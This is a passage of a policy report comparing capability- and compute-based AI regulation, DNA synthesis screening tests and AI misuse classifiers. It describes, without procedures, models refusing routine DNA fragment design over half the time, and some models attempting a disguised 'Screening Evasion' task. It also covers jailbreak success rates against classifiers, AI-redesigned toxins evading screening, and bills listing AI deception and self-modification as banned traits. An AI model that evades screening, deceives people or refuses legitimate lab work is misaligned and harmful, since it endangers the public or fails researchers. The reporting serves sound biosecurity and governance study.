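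The text of the Act supports both sides. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and an internal research model reasonably fits that description. But one recital exempts a provider's own model only if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If an unreleased model writes most of the code for the next commercial one, the company could struggle to argue that this work is inessential. A model that breaks into another company's computers may also have affected someone's rights, though it would be odd for the Act to apply only after the break-in.

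California's law is clearer about internal use. It requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and to send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

### California and New York

California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the state bills that followed put more weight on transparency and less on liability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and manage severe risks.

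California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow the California law's wording closely.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Compute trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
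| Revenue trigger for the main duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

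In both laws, the harm counts only if the model contributes to it in one of the three ways described earlier for California.

To win a case, the state has to show that the developer passed both the compute and revenue thresholds and broke a duty, for example by publishing no framework or by making a false statement about risk. It doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. These laws therefore use compute and revenue to decide which developers must publish documents, and use capability mainly to define what the documents must cover. This makes the laws easy to administer. If a harmless model exceeds 10²⁶ operations, its developer has to produce some documents, which a company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford.

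The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. A prosecutor would have had to prove how dangerous the model was, and a jury would have had to decide how much risk was reasonable. Later amendments removed that prohibition. Unlike California's definition, the June version also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million.

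The $500 million test exempts universities and small companies from the heavier duties, but a developer's sales don't show how dangerous its models are. A start-up with $4 billion from investors and no product could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a framework. It would still have to report serious incidents, because the lighter duties apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

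The harm must also come from a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a federal draft from June 2026 omitted this condition. If criminals used a model's unsupervised cyberattacks against 30 hospitals over a year and two patients died at each, 60 people would have died, but a court that counted 30 separate incidents would find none of them close to the threshold.

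### Three federal bills

That June draft, the Great American AI Act, defined a frontier developer partly by revenue of at least $50 million. According to ArcaMax, its requirement to publish a framework applied from $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as in the states. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. The draft drew heavy criticism for this, and in July its sponsors introduced a narrower bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act.

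Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes tiers of duties, including independent audits, that depend on the developer's size. One sponsor said the bill focused on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the July version would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models.

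By December 4, three proposals were competing, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or released.

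FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE would all let the government block a dangerous model. Independent organisations would test models under FRONTIER and MONITOR, while officials would test them under SAFE.

Hashim and colleagues describe the targets only as "advanced" or "frontier" models, so the number of companies covered will depend on the final definitions. Those definitions matter far more under a licensing bill such as MONITOR than in California, where a company just above the threshold has to publish some documents. Under a licensing bill, a company that is covered can't release its model without a licence, and to get one it has to show that the model is acceptable. This moves the burden of proof from the government to the developer.

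An older proposal, Senate bill 2938, would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket's summary, but would let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, subject to Congress's approval. The European Commission has more freedom, since it can change the EU's 10²⁵ threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects. The American version protects companies from a sudden change by one official, but Congress has struggled to pass any AI law and might take years to approve a new threshold.

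SAFE uses capability in the most original way. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities". A regulator could then allow a model but forbid its developer to build a much stronger one within, say, three months. Such limits require a scale to measure growth, and two reasonable scales could give different results. For example, a model that improves by 5% on a general exam may have doubled the length of the tasks it can do alone.

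Any such regime also depends on having enough people to run it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another proposal for mandatory testing, argues that a requirement to test models before release is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. It adds that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports FRONTIER, takes the opposite view. Quoted by Capitol Releases, he says that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, and he would rely on competing verifiers who are accountable for results. Competition could bring in more experts, but companies would also have a reason to choose the verifier most likely to approve them.

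### Banning precursors to superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines its main target by capability alone. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives two definitions of superintelligence: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

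The sponsors had already changed the first definition once. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that equalled good translators, programmers and tax advisers but surpassed none of them might have met the earlier definition but wouldn't meet the later one.

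The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, much as the lawyer on LessWrong proposed. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to bypass restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

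Reason objects that this would outlaw systems already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but as Reason points out, "automate" has no such qualifier.

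The objection is right about the wording. The trait of deceiving humans may be even broader, since a program that bluffs at poker deceives people. The bill bans building, possessing or funding such a system, so it could cover a student with a capable model on a laptop. Prosecutors would have to prove at least recklessness, and the maximum sentence in some cases is 20 years. A laboratory could hardly claim not to know that its models have the traits after the bill's drafters had announced it.

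One reply is that the bill is meant to stop current frontier development. It would separately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place, and companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell them. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. If they are right that the current path leads to catastrophe, a ban that covers too much may be better than one that misses the first dangerous system.

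But this reply works better for the pause than for the list of traits. The pause has a number that developers can check and ends once the rules are ready, while the ban on the traits is permanent and carries criminal penalties. Casar also said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and spoke of medical breakthroughs, which suggests that the sponsors didn't intend to ban everything the text seems to cover. They could fix much of this problem by defining each trait as a measured level of ability. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. The existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, so the shorter bill would need to define it.

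### Who is covered, and who has to prove it

The table compares the laws and bills. The figures for companies are rough, and nobody can give one for several of the bills until the definitions are settled.

| Law or bill | Who is covered | Companies | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, above 10²⁵ operations | Providers of general-purpose models | Perhaps 5 to 15 | The provider, that its model poses no systemic risk |
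| EU, by designation | Any other provider the Commission selects | No fixed number | The Commission, that the model's capability or impact is equivalent |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Probably 5 to 10 | The state, that the developer passed the triggers and broke a duty |
| FRONTIER, July version | Frontier developers, in tiers by size | A "handful" | The developer, to independent auditors |
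| MONITOR | Developers of advanced models | Unclear | The developer, that its model should be approved |
| SAFE AI | Developers of frontier models | Unclear | The developer, that its model meets federal standards |
| Superintelligence ban | Anyone who builds, funds, possesses or deploys a banned system | No limit | The prosecutor, that the system has a banned trait and the defendant was at least reckless |

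Fixed compute thresholds cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. An H100 chip can do about 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. At $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by mid-2025. If prices halved, a company could reach the EU's presumption threshold for $7 million, and a rule meant for a few very large companies would begin to cover ordinary start-ups. Legislators can raise the threshold, but they would lose coverage, as American officials did when they raised the export limits on computers.

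Modified models can more easily fall outside the rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 10²⁵, so a company could spend nearly $14 million teaching a downloaded copy virology without taking on a provider's duties. The threshold exempts thousands of businesses that make small adjustments, and a lower one would cover many of them. A better exception would depend on the adjustment's purpose.

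The thresholds also miss capable models trained with relatively little compute. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's presumption threshold and a thirtieth of California's threshold. The Commission could designate such a model under Annex XIII. California has no equivalent power, so its legislature would have to change the law.

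### Small models of biology

This gap is clearest for specialised models. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues) discusses models trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, rather than mainly on ordinary text. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate, lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and developers have since built DNA models above that level.

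One example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, using about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 22 times the revoked threshold but less than a quarter of the EU's and about 2% of California's. The developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data to make misuse harder, but including them would have barely changed the amount of computing.

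The EU AI Act may exclude such a model regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input or output that could support designation, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and its rough test for those includes whether they generate language, images or video. Pannu and colleagues note that the Act also excludes models used exclusively for scientific research.

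One proposal is to judge biological AI models by named *capabilities of concern*, derived from the categories that biologists already use for risky experiments. One such capability is generating variants of a virus that evade immunity, the only one of the proposal's examples that researchers had fully demonstrated and validated. A law based on this approach would cover any model with this ability, regardless of the model's size or which virus a user chose.

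Capability criteria are harder to apply than a list of pathogens because somebody has to test models for the capabilities. Pannu and colleagues found no published independent biosecurity assessments of models trained on biological sequences or structures, and a six-person university group can't run a months-long trial before releasing a protein model. Pannu and colleagues propose starting with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic and leaving lesser harms for later. This would reduce the number of models that need serious testing, but a law would still need a simple first check, such as whether the training data included viruses that infect humans. Their list of capabilities, like any other list, will also need updating.

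### Why there is little evidence of effects

It is too early to tell whether the capability laws prevent harm. California's has been in force for 11 months, New York's hasn't taken effect, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers since August. The disasters they address are also rare. If a catastrophe of the size California defines would happen once in 20 years without any law, there would still be a 95% chance of none in a given year.

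Even the visible changes are hard to attribute to the law. Large developers now publish safety frameworks, as California requires, but 16 companies had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and several had done it before the law existed. The law may have made the documents more accurate, because a false statement can now lead to a penalty, or blander, because lawyers now check them. To distinguish these effects, someone would have to compare what companies wrote before and after the law with what they did.

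The texts and their amendments are better evidence of what legislators could agree on. New York replaced a ban on unreasonable risk with a duty to publish, and within about five months the sponsors in Congress dropped their plan to override stronger state laws. Some data on events will come from California, where the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the serious incidents that developers report every year, starting in January 2027.

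## Tests of DNA order screening by list and by function

The market for made-to-order DNA lets researchers compare a list with a function criterion by experiment. A biologist types a genetic sequence into a supplier's website, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. Many suppliers first run the order through software that looks for *sequences of concern*, stretches of genetic code that should trigger a check on the customer who orders them. The software can apply a list, by checking whether the sequence comes from a dangerous organism, or a function criterion, by assessing what the sequence would do in a living cell. Researchers can run the same sequences through several programs and compare the programs' errors without making any DNA, an experiment they could not do with chip exporters or AI companies.

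DNA order screening grew out of alarm in 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from chemicals. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by government and private groups. In the mid-2000s, private groups wrote screening software, which suppliers used voluntarily.

### Matching a name and predicting an effect

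The usual way to apply a list is called *best match*. The software takes every 200-letter stretch of the ordered DNA, including overlapping ones, and finds the known sequence that each most resembles. It also translates the DNA into protein, in all six ways that a cell could read it, and searches again. If the closest match belongs to a listed pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order. The supplier then asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. A vaccine laboratory that gives a satisfactory explanation will normally receive the DNA.

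Screening DNA orders against a list of organisms produces both kinds of coverage error. It can flag a harmless order, because most genes in the plague bacterium have little or nothing to do with disease but can still match a listed organism. It can also miss a harmful gene from an unlisted organism.

Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond sequence similarity*, define function-based screening as predicting a molecule's properties, such as its shape or what it binds to, and flagging those that suggest a harmful effect. In principle, this would catch a redesigned toxin that resembles nothing in a database and clear a gene from the plague bacterium that only helps it digest sugar. They see function-based and list-based screening as complementary. Some existing programs already combine the two, so the published tests compare mixtures rather than a pure list with a pure function criterion.

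### The official definition since 2010

American officials have been trying for several years to shift the definition of a sequence of concern from one based on lists towards one based on function, but they haven't finished.

| Text | What counts as a sequence of concern | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Double-stranded DNA of 200 letters or more that best matches a regulated pathogen or toxin | Nobody; it is voluntary |
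| 2023 guidance | The same test for all DNA and RNA, with an exception for sequences also found in unregulated organisms; later, stretches of 50 letters and anything that contributes to disease or toxicity | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| 2024 framework | At first, a best match to a regulated pathogen or toxin | Federally funded life scientists, who must buy from suppliers that follow it |
| 2026 policy | Whatever a federal list and algorithm identify, in orders of 50 letters or more | Federally funded life scientists, who must buy from certified suppliers |

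The most ambitious change came in 2023, when guidance from the federal health department (HHS, 2023) kept best match as its baseline but added a function criterion. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the department's preparedness office (ASPR), explains that the guidance recommended covering all sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, including those from unregulated organisms, "as soon as it is practical to do so". The guidance set no date for applying this criterion and gave suppliers no method for doing so.

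The 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, but suppliers certified their own compliance. In May 2025 President Trump told agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement arrived on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* confirms that the new policy replaces the framework and will supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance once fully in force. The policy should be fully in force in October 2027.

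Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the screening standards, test the software and maintain the list and algorithm, so it will largely decide whether to screen orders by list or by function. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, had asked the government to extend the definition beyond lists of organisms within 18 months, or by about May 2027. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* finds that efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand also still focus on comparing orders with sequences from known pathogens.

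Whichever definition NIST adopts will apply to only part of the market, because privately funded laboratories can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects American buying requirements to push foreign suppliers towards screening too, but that depends on how much those suppliers want federally funded customers. Two bills in Congress would extend the duty to private sales. In 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese account of the policy, Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could split an order into pieces below the 50-letter minimum. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work in so little time.

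### A test with known answers

NIST has tested whether different programs apply the list in the same way. For *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) prepared 999 fragments of 200 letters each. The 499 fragments "of concern" came from genes that databases link to disease, and were found only in listed organisms. The other 500 came from unlisted organisms not known to cause disease. Six programs classified all the fragments without access to the answers.

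Each of the six programs caught at least 95% of the fragments of concern and classified at least 97% of all fragments correctly. All six agreed with NIST on 923 of the 999 fragments. The other 76 were 43 fragments of concern that at least one program missed and 33 harmless fragments that at least one program flagged. No more than two programs misclassified the same fragment, so a majority vote would have classified every fragment correctly.

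These are good results on an easy test. NIST deliberately chose clear cases and took its correct answers largely from the list, so the test couldn't reveal dangerous sequences that the list omits. The test is better evidence about whether list-based screening is practical to administer. EBRC reports that industry generally supports the pass and fail marks for NIST's test data, whereas AI developers and regulators don't yet have similar agreement on any test of dangerous capabilities.

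The disagreements mostly came from unclear definitions. One program cleared a fragment from the bacterium that causes tularemia because it classified the gene as *housekeeping*, meaning that cells need it for ordinary life. A database of virulence factors lists the same gene because disabling it makes the bacterium less able to cause disease. Official guidance has never defined a housekeeping gene, so both readings are reasonable. Another fragment matched four bacteria that one reference database leaves unclassified and another groups with a listed species, so whether it was of concern depended on which database the program used.

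More than half of the harmless fragments that programs flagged came from one laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which biologists use every day and has dangerous relatives. On average, a program flagged about 1% of the harmless fragments. A supplier that screened 100,000 harmless fragments a month with that error rate would have to review 1,000 of them. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 330 hours, and Laird and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may miss a real threat.

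### When four programs disagree

In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger study designed to find the hard cases. They collected about 1.1 million sequences for a consortium of DNA suppliers, software makers, policymakers and scientists. The sequences covered listed pathogens and toxins, their unlisted relatives, common laboratory organisms and engineered DNA. Four programs screened every sequence and could flag it, clear it or return an "optional flag", meaning the evidence was too weak to decide. Alexanian and colleagues then combined the four results.

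| Answers from the four programs | Combined result |
|---|---|
| At least one flags the sequence and none clears it | Flag |
| At least two clear it and none flags it | No flag |
| None flags it and no more than one clears it | Optional flag |
| At least one flags it and at least one clears it | Disputed |

The programs agreed on 80.5% of the sequences, counting both "flag" and "no flag" as agreement. But many of these were easy cases from harmless organisms. For sequences from regulated threats, agreement fell to 52.8%. This somewhat overstates agreement, because a sequence counts as an agreed flag if one program flags it and the other three are unsure.

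Disputes were much rarer than uncertainty, affecting 4.4% of all sequences and 8.5% of those from regulated threats. That leaves about 39% of the sequences from regulated threats as optional flags, many of them from fungi, whose genes scientists often don't understand well. Alexanian and colleagues argue that a gene nobody understands is hard to misuse. This is plausible, but a supplier still has to decide whether to ship the sequence, and two suppliers could reasonably decide differently.

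The programs' results for viruses differed mostly over names and family relationships, such as whether Araraquara virus should count as high-risk because it is related to Andes virus. Their results for bacteria differed mostly over what a gene does, such as whether one gene in the typhus bacterium helps it cause disease. A list of organisms can settle disputes about names and relationships but not about what a gene does.

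The consortium then wrote a rubric, a set of rules for deciding which sequences to flag. Over 11 months its members made 23 proposals, each supported by scientific literature. They adopted 17 in time for the first version, and nearly all the votes were unanimous. Its rules include flagging Araraquara virus and clearing the typhus gene.

Applying the rubric reduced the number of disputed sequences by 44.3% for controlled viruses, but by only 10.7% across the whole collection, from roughly 48,000 to 43,000. Optional flags fell by 0.3%. The difference is partly because the consortium concentrated on viruses that could cause a pandemic. It is probably also because a committee can decide which viruses count as dangerous more easily than it can discover what an obscure bacterial gene does. The consortium left general criteria based on function for later work.

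These figures measure administrability, meaning whether different people applying the same rule would reach the same answer, but not whether that answer is right. If all four programs cleared a dangerous protein because it resembled nothing in their databases, the study would record agreement. It would record a dispute if only one program caught a dangerous gene, even though that result would be more useful to a supplier than a unanimous mistake.

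The fall in disputes needs the same caution, because the consortium relabelled the test sequences to fit its rubric and the software makers among its members then updated their programs to match. The experts' agreement on what to flag is an achievement, since a government can enforce a definition that suppliers share, but it does not show that the programs became better at stopping an attack.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

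Evasion needs a separate test, in which researchers deliberately change dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes one. The team used freely available AI software to design new versions of hazardous proteins, then checked whether suppliers' screening programs would detect them. They produced more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The experiment took place entirely on computers.

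Thousands of the variants got through the screening programs. Some programs detected them much less reliably than others, even though all were built to catch proteins like the originals. In Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, Eric Horvitz, who led the project, says that before publishing the results, the team worked "quickly and quietly" with those who could repair the software.

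*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the repaired programs detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to keep the original protein's function. At that rate, 3% of such variants would still get through. Some programs may also perform worse than the average, and a customer needs only one supplier that uses a weak program.

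It is uncertain how dangerous the missed variants would have been. Confirming a computer's prediction that a protein works requires making the protein, and nobody should make thousands of toxins for that purpose. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, made harmless proteins instead. They found that AI design systems could not yet reliably rewrite a protein to escape detection while keeping its activity. Testing the designs also took considerable time, skill and money. These findings are reassuring about the systems available in 2025, but less so about later ones.

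In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues later tested four of the repaired programs on much shorter pieces of the redesigned proteins. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 letters without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. The 2024 framework did not require this level of detection.

List matching therefore worked better against this kind of evasion than the first results suggested. The software makers could also respond without waiting for an amendment, because the law didn't specify how a program should search for matches. By contrast, when Nvidia designed the A800 to fall below a published threshold, officials had to rewrite the rule.

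But every variant in these tests began as a known hazardous protein, so the programs could compare it with the original. A protein designed from scratch to have the same effect might not resemble any known hazardous protein. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting such future proteins of concern a significant challenge, and Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues want developers to urgently find other ways of screening.

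### Ruling out one harm at a time

Predicting everything that an unfamiliar protein might do is extremely difficult. Abel and colleagues propose that suppliers instead ask whether they can confidently rule out one particular harmful function. For example, a small specialised model could check only whether a sequence might encode a toxin that damages ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. The model could classify this as ruled out, likely or uncertain, and the supplier would review the order in the last two cases.

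The proposal relies on physical limits on which proteins can work. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of building block, so there are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ possible sequences for a chain of only 75 blocks. Very few do anything useful. Abel and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that fewer than one sequence in 100 billion can perform even a simple binding task. A working protein has to fold into a stable shape, or move in the right way, and put the right chemical groups in the right places. Those requirements leave patterns that a model can learn, even across proteins with little sequence in common.

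Abel and colleagues would start with protein toxins that poison cells. Toxicologists have studied them for decades, their effects depend fairly directly on their structure, and governments already control many of them. They would turn next to the proteins that pandemic-capable viruses use to enter cells. They would leave ways of suppressing the immune system for later, because these depend heavily on the host and on other genes.

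This is a sensible order, but it means that the first function-based rules would be a list of harmful functions instead of organisms, and someone would have to decide which functions belong on it. The list would be much harder to evade by changing a sequence, but screening would still miss a harmful function that nobody had listed.

Abel and colleagues have not yet shown that the approach works, and they acknowledge several unsolved problems. Researchers know little about where biological AI models fail, particularly on proteins unlike the natural ones that make up most of the training data. The models' uncertainty estimates also have to be accurate, since an overconfident prediction that an order is harmless could let a dangerous one through. Short fragments carry little information, and pieces that look harmless separately may have a different effect once joined.

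False alarms could also accumulate. Suppose a supplier ran 50 specialised models, each of which wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sequences. If the errors were independent, the models would together flag about 39% of harmless sequences, and the supplier would need a very large team to review them. Abel and colleagues suggest combining predictions of several molecular properties instead, but that would bring back some of the difficulty the narrow question was meant to avoid.

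The training data are also a risk, because data showing which changes preserve a toxin's effect could help someone make a toxin. Abel and colleagues propose starting with toxins already well described in the open literature. For more sensitive functions, secure laboratories would hold the data and trusted suppliers would receive only the finished models. Outsiders would then find it harder to check the models' error rates, much as AI developers can't check a capability test that the government keeps secret.

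### Molecules and intentions

A function criterion suits DNA partly because a molecule behaves the same way whoever orders it. A toxin that destroys ribosomes does so whether a cancer researcher or a poisoner uses it. But the harm from a chatbot's answer often depends on who asked for it. Harmless and harmful requests can be worded identically, so even a much better text classifier couldn't always distinguish them.

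DNA suppliers also have to consider intent, which they do separately from screening the sequence. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the risk also depends on who is ordering a sequence and why, so suppliers check the customer's identity, institution and stated purpose. Alexanian and colleagues note that this check still needs its own standards, including for unclear cases. Their test of 1.1 million sequences covered only the software's part of the decision. An AI company would find it harder to check its customers, because it often knows little more about a user than an email address and has seconds rather than days to respond.

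A capability criterion for AI more closely resembles biological function, because it concerns what a model can do rather than what a user wants. Regulators could borrow the narrower question and ask whether a developer can rule out its model being able to guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. As in DNA screening, they could treat "unsure" as a reason for further review.

However, ruling out an ability is harder for a model than for a protein. Once a supplier knows a protein's sequence, the protein's possible effects depend on chemistry and on the organism it enters. A model's abilities can change when someone gives it a search tool, trains it further or finds a better way to prompt it. Physics limits how a protein can damage a ribosome, but evaluators can't rely on a comparable limit to how people might get a model to help them.

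## Tests of whether AI uses can be recognised and capabilities measured

To enforce a list of forbidden uses, a company has to recognise forbidden requests, usually within seconds and from the text alone, while a regulator that applies a capability criterion has to find out what a model can do before anyone misuses it. Researchers have tested both kinds of judgment, but the tests are less clear-cut than those of DNA screening because few questions about a language model have known correct answers.

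### Recognising a forbidden use

Large developers commonly use *classifiers*, separate models that read a request or an answer and decide whether it belongs to a prohibited category. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a test of such classifiers on 10,000 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Without the classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded, and with them, 4.4% did. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

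Even at these low error rates, a service that handles 10 million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse another 38,000 of them. An attacker who tried 20 times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success. In practice the chance is probably lower, because a filter that stops a trick once will usually stop it again, and the company can close the account.

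The test also concerned weapons, where the forbidden material is fairly distinctive. Many entries on a use list are harder to recognise. "Rank these six people for me" could come from a recruiter, whose use is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, or from someone picking a quiz team. People also disagree about which prompts are harmful. Han, Rao and colleagues (2024) had three people label each prompt in a test set for *WildGuard*, a safety classifier, and the labellers agreed only moderately.

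In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models three molecular biology tasks and found that different developers' models refused the same request at different rates.

| Task | What the model had to do | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | Design short pieces of DNA that join into a longer sequence | Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each refused more than half the time |
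| Screening Evasion | Disguise a DNA sequence from the programs that screen orders | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 always refused, and Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the time |
| Liquid Handling Robot | Write code for a laboratory robot that joins DNA fragments | Only GPT-5.4 ever refused |

Three models refused the Screening Evasion request every time, even though the researchers had worded it to hide its purpose. This is encouraging for use rules, since it suggests that a good model can recognise some disguised requests. But Claude Sonnet 4 never refused, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, rarely or never did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, and their results probably differed because it had judged Opus 4 potentially more dangerous and given it extra filters for biological weapons.

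Fragment Design has the opposite problem. Biologists use this technique routinely, so a model that refuses it half the time would be a poor assistant for a university laboratory. But we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from these refusals, because the prompts came from researchers rather than real customers with good or bad intentions.

Klyman found that developers' acceptable use policies prohibit different things. Even a classifier that applied one company's policy perfectly would therefore make many mistakes under another's. A person can also divide harmful work into requests that each look harmless, so a classifier that judges one request at a time may miss it.

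### What a dangerous-capability evaluation does

A dangerous-capability evaluation gives a model a task that someone planning harm might need to complete, provides suitable tools and scores the result. AI companies have used one such evaluation, ABC-Bench from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, before releasing models. It tests *agents*, models that can run programs and act on the results, rather than asking multiple-choice questions.

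Each agent could write and run code, and in two of the tasks it could also search the web. A program checked each answer against criteria fixed in advance, such as whether the DNA pieces would join correctly, and gave partial credit for each criterion met. Every model attempted each task ten times.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues hired biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of Python programming. The biologists had up to five hours for each task, couldn't use AI and earned $200 per task. The table shows average scores, out of 1, for the biologists and five of the eight models. Refused attempts don't count towards a score.

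| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (mostly refused) | Always refused | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | Always refused | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Every model beat the median expert on the tasks it attempted. The models did best on tasks with published protocols and worst on Screening Evasion, which has no published method and requires some invention.

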